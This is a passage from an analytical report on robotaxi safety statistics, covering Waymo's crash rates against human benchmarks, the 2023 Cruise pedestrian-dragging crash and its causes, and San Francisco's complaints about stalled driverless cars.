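That leaves about six claims for 35.2 million supervised miles, or 0.17 per million. Property-damage claims were therefore four to five times as frequent without the safety driver. But these counts are small. If the two rates had been equal, chance would have put three or more of the nine claims in the driverless miles about 5% of the time. Rounding could also shift the total by one claim.

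When Waymo (2023) announced the study, it said that its cars were significantly safer than those driven by humans, and the claims data from driverless operation support that. On property damage, though, the best guess is that the cars were less safe without a safety driver than with one. The property damage rates with and without a safety driver were both far below the human rate, so a passenger could reasonably prefer the driverless car to a human taxi, even if an engineer worried about what had changed once the safety driver left.

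The absence of bodily-injury claims is also good evidence that the driverless cars did better than human drivers, but it is almost no help in judging whether they did as well as supervised cars. At the human baseline of 1.11 claims per million miles, the driverless cars should have had about 4.3 claims, and the chance of having none was about 1%. The 92% reduction under supervision corresponds to about three claims in 35.2 million miles. At that rate, the driverless cars should have had only a third of a claim.

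A follow-up study covered 25.3 million driverless miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that it found nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims, 88% and 92% below the human baseline. Waymo (2024) reports reductions of 86% and 90% compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, many of which have automatic emergency braking and similar aids. The property-damage rate works out to 0.36 claims per million miles, half the rate in the first study but twice the reconstructed supervised rate, with an interval from 0.7 to 6 times. The bodily-injury rate, 0.08 per million miles, is about the same as the supervised rate.

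The gap seems to have narrowed, but the follow-up compares newer software driving alone with older software driving under supervision, partly in different cities, so it doesn't show what a safety driver would have added to the newer software. Chen and Shladover also object that the first study combined data from San Francisco and Phoenix, and that its human baseline relied on estimates of how far the insured drivers had driven.

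Liability claims are a narrow measure of what safety drivers did because they leave out most crashes in which the other party was plainly at fault. Nearly all the collisions Waymo's safety drivers prevented in 2019 would have involved another person's error. The study's comparison is fair to the driverless cars in another respect, because it counts a crash as supervised if the software was engaged at any time in the five seconds before impact. A safety driver's last-moment takeover therefore doesn't remove the crash from the software's record.

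### What the federal crash reports add

The Standing General Order requires companies to state who was operating a car when it crashed, so its files cover driving both with and without safety drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, examined the reports filed for July 2021 to December 2024. It counted 736 crashes after excluding duplicate reports, crashes during manual driving or on private property, and incidents that weren't really crashes.

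Their counts allow a rough check on Waymo in Phoenix. They list 136 crashes there, across all companies and both kinds of driving, and their crash rates imply that Waymo's driverless cars covered about 28 million miles in the area. Even if those cars had been in all 136 crashes, the rate would be 4.8 per million miles, or about 6 with the parking-lot scrapes and trivial touches that the study excluded. Schwall and colleagues counted 3.1 real contact events per million miles in supervised testing around Phoenix, with a Poisson interval of 1.9 to 4.9. Taken at face value, these figures mean that Waymo's contact rate in Phoenix at most doubled after the safety drivers left, and the change may have been much smaller.

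The reports also show whether crashes became more serious. Teoh and colleagues judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, disregarding the company name and expensive sensors on the car, and answered yes or maybe for 159. These police-reportable crashes included 64 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes (17%) and 25 of its other 116 (22%), almost all of which happened with a safety driver. For Cruise, the figures were 41 of 112 driverless crashes (37%) and 9 of the other 29 (31%).

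If safety drivers had mainly been preventing serious crashes and letting trivial ones through, the share of crashes that were police-reportable should have risen once the drivers left. Waymo's share didn't rise, and Cruise's small rise could easily be chance. This test is weak because it doesn't account for miles driven. If serious and trivial crashes had both doubled per mile, the share would have stayed the same.

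IIHS researchers Teoh and Kidd also studied the program when it was Google's and its cars still had safety drivers. They found in 2017 that those cars crashed 64% less often than human drivers. The new study found a similar difference, 68%, for Waymo's driverless cars. But the two studies used different human benchmarks and covered different cities and software, and the earlier one adjusted for the police-reporting threshold but not for crashes that people fail to report. The similarity therefore doesn't show that removing the driver from a given car has no effect.

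Waymo could make a much better comparison than these improvised ones, because it knows how many miles its cars drove under supervision. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, a 2023 paper by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, excludes crashes with a trained specialist behind the wheel because the specialist's contribution is difficult to separate from the software's. That justifies keeping supervised crashes out of a study of driverless service, but it is a poor reason for not publishing their rate separately.

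Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin could in principle provide another before-and-after comparison, since Tesla first ran it with monitors on board and later removed them in stages. The comparison would require the miles driven at each stage and crash reports that show whether a monitor was present. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS's press release on the new study, says that companies other than Waymo do not volunteer their driverless mileage, though it does not name Tesla. Without mileage, crash counts could not show whether Tesla's crash rate changed from one stage to the next.

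### How Waymo's driverless record grew

The comparison with human drivers uses much more data. It developed in steps because each kind of crash becomes measurable only after enough miles, and serious-injury crashes take the most miles to measure.

Victor, Kusano and colleagues covered the first million driverless miles, nearly all of them around Phoenix. Chen and Shladover report that the Waymo car was stationary in 55% of the 20 contact events and that two of the events were severe enough for a federal crash-sampling program. Nobody reported an injury. The Poisson interval for 20 events is 12 to 31, well above the 7.5 per million miles implied by Waymo's 2019 what-if counts. The observed rate is also far above the later Phoenix average, either because the software improved or because Waymo counted lighter touches in the first million miles. A million miles was enough to measure the rate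 of light contacts but not the rate of injury crashes, since human drivers would cover that distance without an injury crash about 6% of the time.

Injuries became measurable at 7.1 million miles, which Waymo reached in October 2023 with service in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Kusano and colleagues built the human benchmark from police records in the same counties, using only passenger vehicles on surface streets and weighting the three places by Waymo's mileage. They then corrected for injury crashes that nobody reports. If a share $s$ of crashes goes unreported, the full rate is

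$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{r_{\text{reported}}}{1 - s}$$

With $s$ at 32%, correcting for unreported crashes raises the human rate from 1.92 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.8. Waymo's rate was 0.41, which is 85% lower than the corrected human rate and 79% lower than the uncorrected one, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the estimate of unreported crashes. For police-reported crashes, Waymo's rate was 2.1, or 55% lower than the uncorrected human rate of 4.68.

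The injury rate was based on only three crashes. According to Jang, the journal version of the study reports an 80% reduction, and one additional injury crash would account for the whole difference.

Minor crashes were harder to compare, even though Waymo had many more of them. Kusano and colleagues considered two human benchmarks for property-damage crashes in San Francisco. Corrected police records gave 10.49 crashes per million miles, while the ride-hail study that Cruise had used gave 64.9. The result depended on which benchmark was used, because they differed sixfold. About half of Waymo's collisions changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour, and nobody knows how many collisions that minor human drivers have. Kusano and colleagues called the comparison inconclusive.

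With 56.7 million miles of data, Waymo's researchers could separate crashes by type. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that they divided the crashes into eleven groups and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. They also had enough miles to compare serious-injury crash rates with those of human drivers. Human drivers have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles on streets like Waymo's, so even a fleet with no such crashes would have to drive roughly 14 million miles to show a difference at 95% confidence, and the earlier study's 7.1 million miles were too few.

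Waymo now publishes the comparison on a website that it updates with the federal reports. The latest release covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. According to Waymo, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the human benchmark, or three instead of an expected 58. The table compares these results with the earlier ones and the IIHS figure. All its intervals except IIHS's own are Poisson intervals that treat the human benchmark as exact, so they understate the uncertainty.

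| Driverless miles | Crashes counted | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million (Kusano and colleagues) | Police-reported | 2.1 | 4.68 | 55% (26 to 75%) |
| 7.1 million (Kusano and colleagues) | Any reported injury | 0.41 | 2.80 | 85% (56 to 97%) |
| About 50 million (Teoh and colleagues) | Police-reportable | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60 to 75%) |
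| 271.3 million (Waymo) | Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79 to 85%) |
| 271.3 million (Waymo) | Airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77 to 85%) |
| 271.3 million (Waymo) | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85 to 99%) |

Waymo's injury-crash rate looks higher in the latest release than it did at 7.1 million miles, but the earlier rate was based on only three crashes, which is compatible with any rate from 0.09 to 1.2 per million miles. The human benchmark also rose, because Waymo's driving shifted to busier places and the website now adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most.

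The serious-injury result calls for some caution because it rests on only three crashes. Waymo also relies on police reports to decide which injuries were serious, and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. The airbag result is more reliable, since an airbag either went off or didn't. If anything, the airbag comparison favors human drivers, because the benchmark leaves out their unreported airbag crashes.

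Safety drivers had prevented nearly all the angled collisions in the 2019 replays, but injury crashes of this kind have been rare in Waymo's driverless service. Waymo lists 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. Rear-end injury crashes, which the car in front can seldom avoid, were also below the benchmark but by a smaller margin, with 88 compared with an expected 169. They now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

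### An outside count and its awkward results

The IIHS result is an outside check on the studies in the previous section, which Waymo employees wrote. It still depends on Waymo's mileage figures and on crash reports written by the companies, but Teoh and colleagues decided which crashes to count. Two of the three authors had to agree on each case, and they discussed any case without that agreement. Their judgments were subjective but seem reasonably consistent, since police involvement appears in the federal data for 68% of the crashes they judged reportable and 16% of those they judged not reportable.

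The reduction was 68% overall but varied widely between cities. It was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human one according to the paper, or 4% according to the press release.

The Austin figure is very uncertain because it is based on only two police-reportable crashes in just over half a million miles. The rate is 3.6 per million miles, with an interval of roughly 0.4 to 13, so Waymo could have been far safer than Austin's drivers or far more dangerous. Waymo reports on its own website that, over 21 million Austin miles by June 2026, it had 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark.

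The San Francisco data are more informative, because 25 crashes over about 16 million miles is a large enough sample to take seriously. Waymo had 1.56 police-reportable crashes per million miles there, 35% below the human rate of 2.40. But Kusano and colleagues put the human rate of police-reported crashes in San Francisco at 5.86, and Waymo's rate would be 73% below that benchmark.

The two benchmarks cover different places. Kusano and colleagues used San Francisco County, where the streets are dense and crashes are frequent. Teoh and colleagues used the Census Bureau's urbanized area, which extends well beyond the city. Waymo drove mostly in the denser part, so the county benchmark is probably closer to what its cars faced, and the 35% reduction probably understates the difference. But the choice of boundary could more than double the human rate, which is a reason to be wary of any single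 percentage for San Francisco, including the 90% reduction in injury crashes on Waymo's website.

Another bias favors the driverless cars. A car with a human driver always has at least one person on board who could be hurt, while a robotaxi often drives empty between trips. Of Waymo's 64 police-reportable driverless crashes, 31 involved an empty car. Nobody was injured in 25 of those (81%), compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with passengers (55%). Putting fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it isn't evidence of better driving. IIHS counted no deaths in Waymo's 50 million miles. At the human rate, about one fatal crash would have been expected over that distance, which is too short to show whether the driverless cars have a lower rate of fatal crashes.

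Teoh and colleagues also note that their human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. It measures how people drive on average, and a safety driver sets a higher standard. Waymo's cars can therefore crash much less often than human drivers and still have crashes that a safety driver would have prevented.

### The crashes that remain

Cruise and most other companies don't publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, but their crash types can still be compared. Jang assembled 2,450 federal crash reports from all companies and used a language model to sort the narratives by type. The comparison uses only the 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024, because the national sample of police-reported human crashes ends in 2024. Between 456 and 576 of the 828 involved driverless cars, depending on how one reads the operator field. Waymo enters "none" for a driverless car, while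 Cruise entered "remote", so a researcher who selects only "none" finds almost no crashes from companies other than Waymo.

Two differences held up under every definition Jang tried. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, as in a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, made up 0.23 to 0.46 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. For single-vehicle crashes, such as running off the road, the range was 0.19 to 0.56. These figures describe the mix of crashes and not their frequency. If $R_k$ is the ratio of the automated to the human rate for crash type $k$, and $R$ is the same ratio for all crashes, then the ratio of shares is

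$$\frac{\text{automated share}_k}{\text{human share}_k} = \frac{R_k}{R}$$

A type of crash can therefore become a smaller share of the total simply because other crashes have become more common, but that didn't happen with Waymo. The IIHS figures give an $R_k$ of 0.15 for single-vehicle crashes and an $R$ of 0.32, and their quotient of 0.47 falls within Jang's range. The agreement is reassuring, although both studies use largely the same crash reports. Nobody outside Cruise can make the same check for its cars.

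In rear-end crashes, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle. Their ratio of striking to struck was 0.12, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.23. The ratio among human drivers is 1, because every rear-end crash between two cars has one striking and one struck vehicle. Without the largest operator, the driverless ratio was 0.14, but the interval widened to between 0 and 0.45.

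A car that brakes abruptly would also get hit from behind more often, which would lower this ratio without making the car safer. Jang sees no sign of that, because driverless cars in rear-end crashes were not stationary unusually often (52% of these cases, compared with 65% for human drivers' cars). But a car that brakes too sharply may still be moving when the vehicle behind hits it, so these figures don't rule out abrupt braking. Crash rates are more informative. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles hit Waymo's driverless cars from behind 40% less often per mile than they hit human drivers' cars, with an interval running from 65% less often to 3% more often. Waymo's cars may brake more sharply than they need to, but if so, the data don't show that they get hit from behind more often than human drivers' cars.

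The company's account of a crash can also affect how researchers classify it. The recorded contact areas showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the language model identified only seven of these from the companies' narratives. Jang therefore used the recorded contact areas for the rear-end analysis. Teoh and colleagues read the narratives themselves to decide which vehicle had struck the other, and found redactions in nearly all of them.

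Jang's scheme classifies each crash by its first harmful event, as many crash databases do. It therefore puts a crash where the car touches a pedestrian and stops in the same category as one where the car hits a pedestrian and drives on with the person underneath.

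## Why did a Cruise robotaxi drag a pedestrian, and could supervised testing have shown the fault?

On the night of October 2, 2023, near 5th and Market Streets in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car ran her over, stopped, and then pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath it. She was severely injured.

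Most of the evidence comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned and filed with the CPUC (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what Cruise had told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analyzed the crash itself. Exponent worked from Cruise's own data, and the public version of its analysis is heavily redacted. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, merged the two reports' timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and disputed several of their conclusions. He advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible.

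### Two collisions within three seconds

The robotaxi, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane, with a Nissan beside it on the left. Shortly after the light turned green, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking. It carried her on its hood and then its roof before she fell into the robotaxi's lane.

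The times below count from the moment the robotaxi touched her.

| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk | about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | about 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
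| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car moves again, dragging her | up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A wheel-speed discrepancy triggers a stop | slowing |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet farther on | 0 |

The robotaxi's software accurately tracked the Nissan and the pedestrian until the Nissan hit her. Almost five seconds before the robotaxi hit her too, their predicted paths were already consistent with a collision. But the software used those predictions only to check whether either would get in the robotaxi's way. According to Exponent, it did not check whether they might hit each other, so the robotaxi kept going at about 18 mph while the Nissan hit the pedestrian in the next lane.

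The software then lost track of the pedestrian intermittently as she tumbled over the Nissan, and last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before impact. It finally braked because it detected something in the road ahead, regardless of what it was. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software malfunction that could have contributed to the crash. The problem was how Cruise had designed the system to use the data it had.

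Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided hitting her if it had commanded braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact. She landed in the lane at that moment, so a response to her landing would have had to be instant. The software took about half a second to command braking, and the car had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her.

A human driver would probably not have avoided her either, in Exponent's view. That is plainly right for a driver who reacted only when she landed, because even people who expect a hazard typically take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond. It is less convincing for a driver who saw the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. For unexpected hazards at night, Exponent uses a response time of 2.0 to 3.0 seconds, followed by 1.1 to 1.2 seconds of braking. Those times add up to more than 2.9 seconds, but adding them overstates what the driver needs. A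 car that brakes steadily to a stop covers only half the distance it would have covered at full speed in the same time. If $T$ is the time the car would take to reach the pedestrian at a steady speed, $t_r$ the driver's response time and $t_b$ the braking time, the car stops short of her when

$$t_r + \frac{t_b}{2} < T$$

With $T$ at 2.9 seconds and $t_b$ at 1.2 seconds, a driver would have to respond within 2.3 seconds to stop in time, or within about 2.1 seconds if the brakes take as long to engage as Exponent's figure for the robotaxi implies. A quick driver who braked hard on seeing the Nissan hit the pedestrian could have done so. Exponent accepts that some drivers would have braked then, while others would have missed the collision or seen no need to react. A trained safety driver watching the road would be more likely than most people to brake.

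Koopman argues that the robotaxi was already going too fast. It sped up by about 8 mph while the woman was walking across its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. He thinks this conflicted with California's crosswalk law, which requires drivers to slow down "or take any other action" needed to keep the pedestrian safe. Cruise could argue that the "or" allowed it to do something other than slow down. But Koopman has a good point about safety, since a slower car would have had more time to stop when she came back into its lane.

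### Why the car started moving again

Once a Cruise car detected a collision, its collision detection subsystem estimated how serious the collision was and selected the car's response, based partly on what the car had hit and on which side. Unless the object was a motor vehicle or something similarly large, the software treated it as a vulnerable road user, meaning a person outside a vehicle, even if it couldn't identify the object. The software was therefore already responding as though the car had hit a person, so Exponent concludes that the trouble with classifying the pedestrian did not affect what happened after impact.

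However, the subsystem had the wrong position for the pedestrian. It located impacts by looking up where the software had been tracking objects just beforehand. The pedestrian's track came from lidar, sensors that measure distance with laser pulses. The car's body blocked much of their view of the road immediately in front of it, and they could detect only her raised leg, bent out toward the next lane. The subsystem placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her and a wheel had gone over her.

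Under Cruise's rules, a car that hit a person head-on was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay there. But the software had recorded a side impact, after which the car was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane to reach a minimal risk condition away from moving traffic. Pulling over is reasonable if a cyclist brushes against a door and rides off, but very dangerous if someone is under the car.

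Even under the side-impact rule, the car should have stayed put, because it was already in the outermost lane. But the digital map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software didn't treat the spot as a place to stop. The car started forward 0.05 seconds after it stopped. According to Exponent, it would have stayed still if either the software had identified the side of the impact correctly or the map had been correct. Exponent calls the mistaken detection of a side impact the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. Koopman objects that map errors are inevitable and that a car has to be safe despite them.

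Wheel slip ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, and the traction control system, which reacts to spinning wheels, activated 3.8 seconds after the impact. The left rear wheel's rotation then diverged increasingly from that of the other wheels. According to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, this led the car's internal checks to flag a failed wheel-speed sensor. Cruise's software sorted malfunctions into five "degraded states" according to how much driving ability the car had left, and the state for this fault required the car to stop immediately.

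The car stopped because it mistook a wheel-speed discrepancy for a fault in its own equipment. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time, and the software briefly detected her legs, but it never identified them as part of a person or tracked them. Without the discrepancy, the car could have kept driving for up to 100 feet or a full block while looking for a place to pull over.

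### What a safety driver would have changed

A collision like the first one could have happened during supervised testing. It was rare, but a pedestrian in the road, an inattentive driver and a second vehicle close by are all ordinary. The closing summary of the federal investigation, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), counts 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians. Five involved a collision, and three of those caused injuries. NHTSA had asked Cruise to separate incidents with a safety driver on board from those without one, but the summary doesn't give the breakdown.

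If a safety driver had braked when the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the log would have shown a takeover and no contact, but the sensor data would still have shown the software losing track of a person a few feet away. Engineers could have replayed the event to see whether the car would have hit her without the driver's intervention. Cruise seems to have had suitable tools, because its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, suggested something similar the morning after the crash. According to Luu, he proposed simulating the crash with the robotaxi in the Nissan's place, which he thought might be "quite powerful".

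Other weaknesses would have been visible even when the safety driver didn't take over. If the software habitually sped up toward people in crosswalks when it predicted they would be clear in time, the pattern would have appeared in data from thousands of uneventful trips. Supervised data could therefore have revealed much of what went wrong before the impact, if someone had looked for it.

A safety driver, however, would probably have prevented the second movement or quickly ended it. This is an inference from how people drive, since neither Exponent nor Koopman describes a supervised Cruise car in the same situation. But Exponent concludes that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating, and Koopman expects that a safety driver would have noticed the car running over a pedestrian and intervened.

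This is plausible, though the timing is tight. The car began to move again 1.83 seconds after impact. By the response times Exponent uses, a safety driver who was ready for trouble would have been braking by then. A surprised driver might have needed two or three seconds, and the car would have crept forward before stopping. In either case, the driver would have taken over at about the time the car's movement became dangerous, so the log would have contained little or none of the dragging.

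If a safety driver had taken over, a simulation of what the car would have done otherwise could have shown the dragging only if it continued past the first contact, which Waymo's 2019 replays did not. The simulation would also have needed to model how a body and a car move together and what the sensors can detect beneath the bumper.

Supervised testing might still have revealed the fault if the software kept recording its intended response after the driver took over. An engineer could then have found a collision labeled "side impact" when the video showed a frontal one. But a supervised car would have had to hit something low on the ground, and the company would have had to examine a response that the car planned but never carried out.

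### What is known about Cruise's testing

In an earlier safety report on its self-driving cars, GM listed post-crash behavior among twelve elements from federal guidance that its development "fully addresses". But we can't tell from a heading in the report which tests the company ran, or whether any of them involved a person under the car.

The technical analysis does not settle this either. Exponent examined Cruise's documents on how the car should respond to collisions and describes the design in enough detail to explain the error. It did not review Cruise's overall safety systems and lacked the time to evaluate every relevant aspect of the software. Redactions cover much of the passage on how the car chose a response. The visible text explains how the subsystem was meant to work but does not describe any tests before the crash.

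Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes how, after October 2, the company reviewed historical driving data and ran simulations to find out when the fault could recur. This work took about three weeks. The filing contains no evidence that Cruise had run such simulations before it removed its safety drivers.

In a letter of November 27, 2023, *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023), NHTSA asked Cruise whether its validation documents before the crash had included scenarios with a vulnerable road user beneath the vehicle. It also asked whether the design requirements had covered the car's behavior after a crash with such a person. NHTSA gave Cruise six more weeks for part of its reply because there was so much data to review (*ODI Response*, 2023). The closing summary of January 2025 does not give Cruise's answers, so Cruise may never have tested this scenario, or it may have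 run tests that the car passed.

### The aftermath and the recall

Cruise's handling of the crash did the company more damage than the crash alone might have. By the next morning more than 100 employees had been told about the dragging, but staff who briefed regulators that day did not mention it. They relied on a video to show it, but a bad internet connection disrupted the video in three of the meetings. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, although the Standing General Order asks for post-crash details. The federal record of a driverless crash can therefore omit its worst part. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead regulators and blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward them. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, though NBC Bay Area notes that the company could still operate with a safety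 driver aboard. Vogt resigned, and in 2024 Cruise agreed to a $1.5 million penalty over its crash reports, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. By January 2025 Cruise had ceased operations.

Cruise recalled the collision detection subsystem in November 2023. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 units of driverless software produced over the two years before the recall. The defect was that the car might pull over after a collision when it should have stayed still, for instance after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. Cruise remedied this with a software update and stated that the updated car would have remained stationary on October 2, but it did not explain what had changed in how the software chose between stopping and pulling over.

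Cruise installed the update in its supervised test cars first and planned to add it to the driverless fleet before driverless service resumed. This suggests that the supervised cars had the same subsystem, even though the 950 recalled units were all driverless. Cruise probably left the supervised cars out of the recall because a safety driver could stop the car from pulling over. For the same reason, supervised driving was a poor way to check the update, so evidence that it worked had to come mainly from simulation or staged tests.

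The update did not address the car's behavior before the impact, such as its failure to anticipate the Nissan's collision. NHTSA had opened its investigation into whether Cruise cars drove carefully enough around pedestrians in general. It closed the case because the recall addressed the post-collision defect and Cruise's software was no longer driving cars on public roads. The agency noted that the Cruise car had tried to avoid the person in all five pedestrian collisions.

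Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company had driven a little over five million miles in total. Its estimate works out to 0.01 to 0.1 such collisions per million miles, compared with Waymo's human benchmark of about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. The comparison is rough because a risk of serious injury isn't the same as a serious injury. Still, at the high end of Cruise's range, this fault alone would have caused dangerous collisions about half as often as human drivers have serious-injury crashes from all causes.

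### An edge case or a foreseeable hazard?

The day after the crash, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether the company should ground its fleet until it had a quick fix for detecting pedestrians under or very near the car. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided the data didn't justify grounding the fleet, given its overall safety record. Quinn Emanuel reports that Vogt called the crash an extremely rare event and an "edge case", the industry's term for an unusual situation at the limits of what a system can handle.

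He had a reasonable case if the event meant everything that happened that night. The Nissan had to throw the pedestrian into the next lane, her leg had to be the only part of her that lidar could detect, and the map had to be wrong at that spot. A list of test scenarios would be unlikely to contain that exact combination. According to Koopman, some staff thought it "unrealistic" to track a person through such a collision.

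But the recall describes a much broader hazard, involving a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path and not requiring a second vehicle. Someone could trip in a crosswalk, fall off a bicycle or be lying in the road after an earlier crash. The recall's wording supports Koopman's argument that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

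Engineers doing a hazard analysis would ask how a car could come to move with a person underneath it, then consider what would happen if each piece of information behind the decision to move were wrong. If the car mistook a frontal impact for a side one, it could drag someone, while the opposite mistake would leave it blocking a lane for a while. Because dragging someone is far worse, the car should stay still even when the chance of a person underneath is small.

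A simple calculation shows how small. Let $p$ be the probability that someone is under the car, $D$ the harm of moving if so, and $B$ the cost of blocking the lane needlessly if not. Staying still is the better choice when

$$pD > (1-p)B$$

If driving onto or dragging a person is a thousand times worse than blocking the lane, the car should stay still whenever the probability $p$ that moving would do so is above about 0.1%. The factor of a thousand is invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend on its exact value. The probability was surely higher than 0.1% after the software had lost track of a pedestrian a few feet away and then detected a collision with something it presumed to be a person.

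Staged tests would have been less certain to show the fault. Cruise could have driven a car over a soft dummy lying on a closed course and watched whether the car stayed put. But the software might have correctly registered a frontal impact with a dummy lying flat, or the car might have stayed put because its map was accurate. To find this fault, testers would have had to vary the dummy's posture and position many times. A more direct method is to feed the software a false side impact and see whether anything else keeps the car from moving, which nothing did on October 2.

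Cruise's engineers were able to study the problem in three weeks of simulation after the crash, once they knew what to look for. Before the crash, they might not have chosen it from a long list of other rare problems. A careful hazard analysis would probably still have identified the danger of moving with a trapped person, even if it didn't predict how the software would come to make that mistake.

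Koopman's main technical proposal is that after a collision, a car should wait for remote assistance before it moves. The Cruise car could have done this without correct tracking or a correct map. The wait could have been short, because remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over.

It is less clear whether those staff would have given the right instruction. Cruise's incident team first graded the crash as minor, apparently because of what remote assistance had reported, and upgraded it to major two hours after the impact. Yet one remote operator later recalled seeing the pedestrian flung onto the robotaxi's hood and hearing the bumps. Quinn Emanuel could not interview the operator to verify this account, which fits poorly with Exponent's finding that the pedestrian had landed face down in the road. Staff could have been relied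 on to give the right instruction only if they had a clear view of what had happened and orders to keep the car still when in doubt. But if a confused operator had given no instruction, the car would have stayed where it was, which was the safest thing it could do.

Koopman also concludes that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, more for business and publicity than for safety. He says earlier incidents in which its cars had interfered with emergency crews were ample warning. A safety driver would very probably have spared the pedestrian most or all of the dragging, and might have prevented the robotaxi from hitting her. But keeping safety drivers for another year would not have uncovered the fault, because they would have kept stopping the car before it could pull over. The extra time would have helped find it only if Cruise had spent some of it analyzing and staging what its cars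 would do after a collision if nobody stopped them.

The car moved forward because of a rule meant to clear the road. Koopman suspects that Cruise designed its cars to do this so quickly partly because it had been intensely criticized for driverless cars that stalled and blocked traffic.

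## Why did stranded vehicles become a public problem after the drivers left?

San Franciscans had been complaining about stalled robotaxis for more than a year before the Cruise crash. In late May 2022, managers at the city's emergency department began noticing 911 calls about driverless cars stopped in traffic lanes. In June, Cruise received permission to charge for rides in 30 driverless cars, at night and outside the city center. It later asked to serve the whole city around the clock. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), which manages the streets and runs the Muni buses and trains, objected. SFMTA's *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (2023) counts 92 incidents between late May and December 2022, and states that "no one anticipated" such obstructions.

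Robotaxis had been stopping unexpectedly for years, because engineers design the software to stop the car when it can't find a safe way forward. A safety driver ended such stops within seconds. Without a safety driver, the same fault can strand the car for an hour, because it stays there until the software finds a way forward, remote assistance advises it, or a crew comes to drive it away. The crew may have to get through the traffic that the car is holding up.

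Without a driver, even a trivial problem can need outside help. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026), an Italian news article, reports that Waymo works with the delivery company DoorDash to send gig workers to close doors left open on its cars. In December 2022, San Francisco's dispatchers received three alerts about Cruise passengers who weren't answering remote staff. The city sent police and firefighters, who found a sleeping passenger each time. A safety driver would have closed the door or woken the passenger, and probably nobody would have recorded it.

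### What San Francisco counted

The city learned of the 92 incidents largely from people who had seen a stopped car or were stuck behind one. After merging repeated reports of the same event, SFMTA found that 88% of the incidents happened on streets with Muni service and 19% in intersections. In 15% of them, several Cruise cars had stopped together, blocking more than one lane or direction. The stops seemed to last from a few minutes to hours.

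SFMTA assumed it was missing many stops because Cruise's commercial fleet ran late at night, when few people were around to report them. Most reports involved Cruise, but SFMTA warned that this might be only because Waymo had driven fewer driverless miles. In later comments on Waymo's draft permit, SFMTA wrote that Waymo's limited record of incidents had worsened during 2023.

At a California Public Utilities Commission conference on August 7, 2023, city officials presented *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (Nicholson, Luttropp et al., 2023), which reported almost 600 incidents since driverless operation began. The fire department, which Nicholson led, had also logged about 50 written reports of interference that year. Some described cars that blocked the way to an emergency or the entrance to a fire station, and others described cars that drove into emergency scenes.

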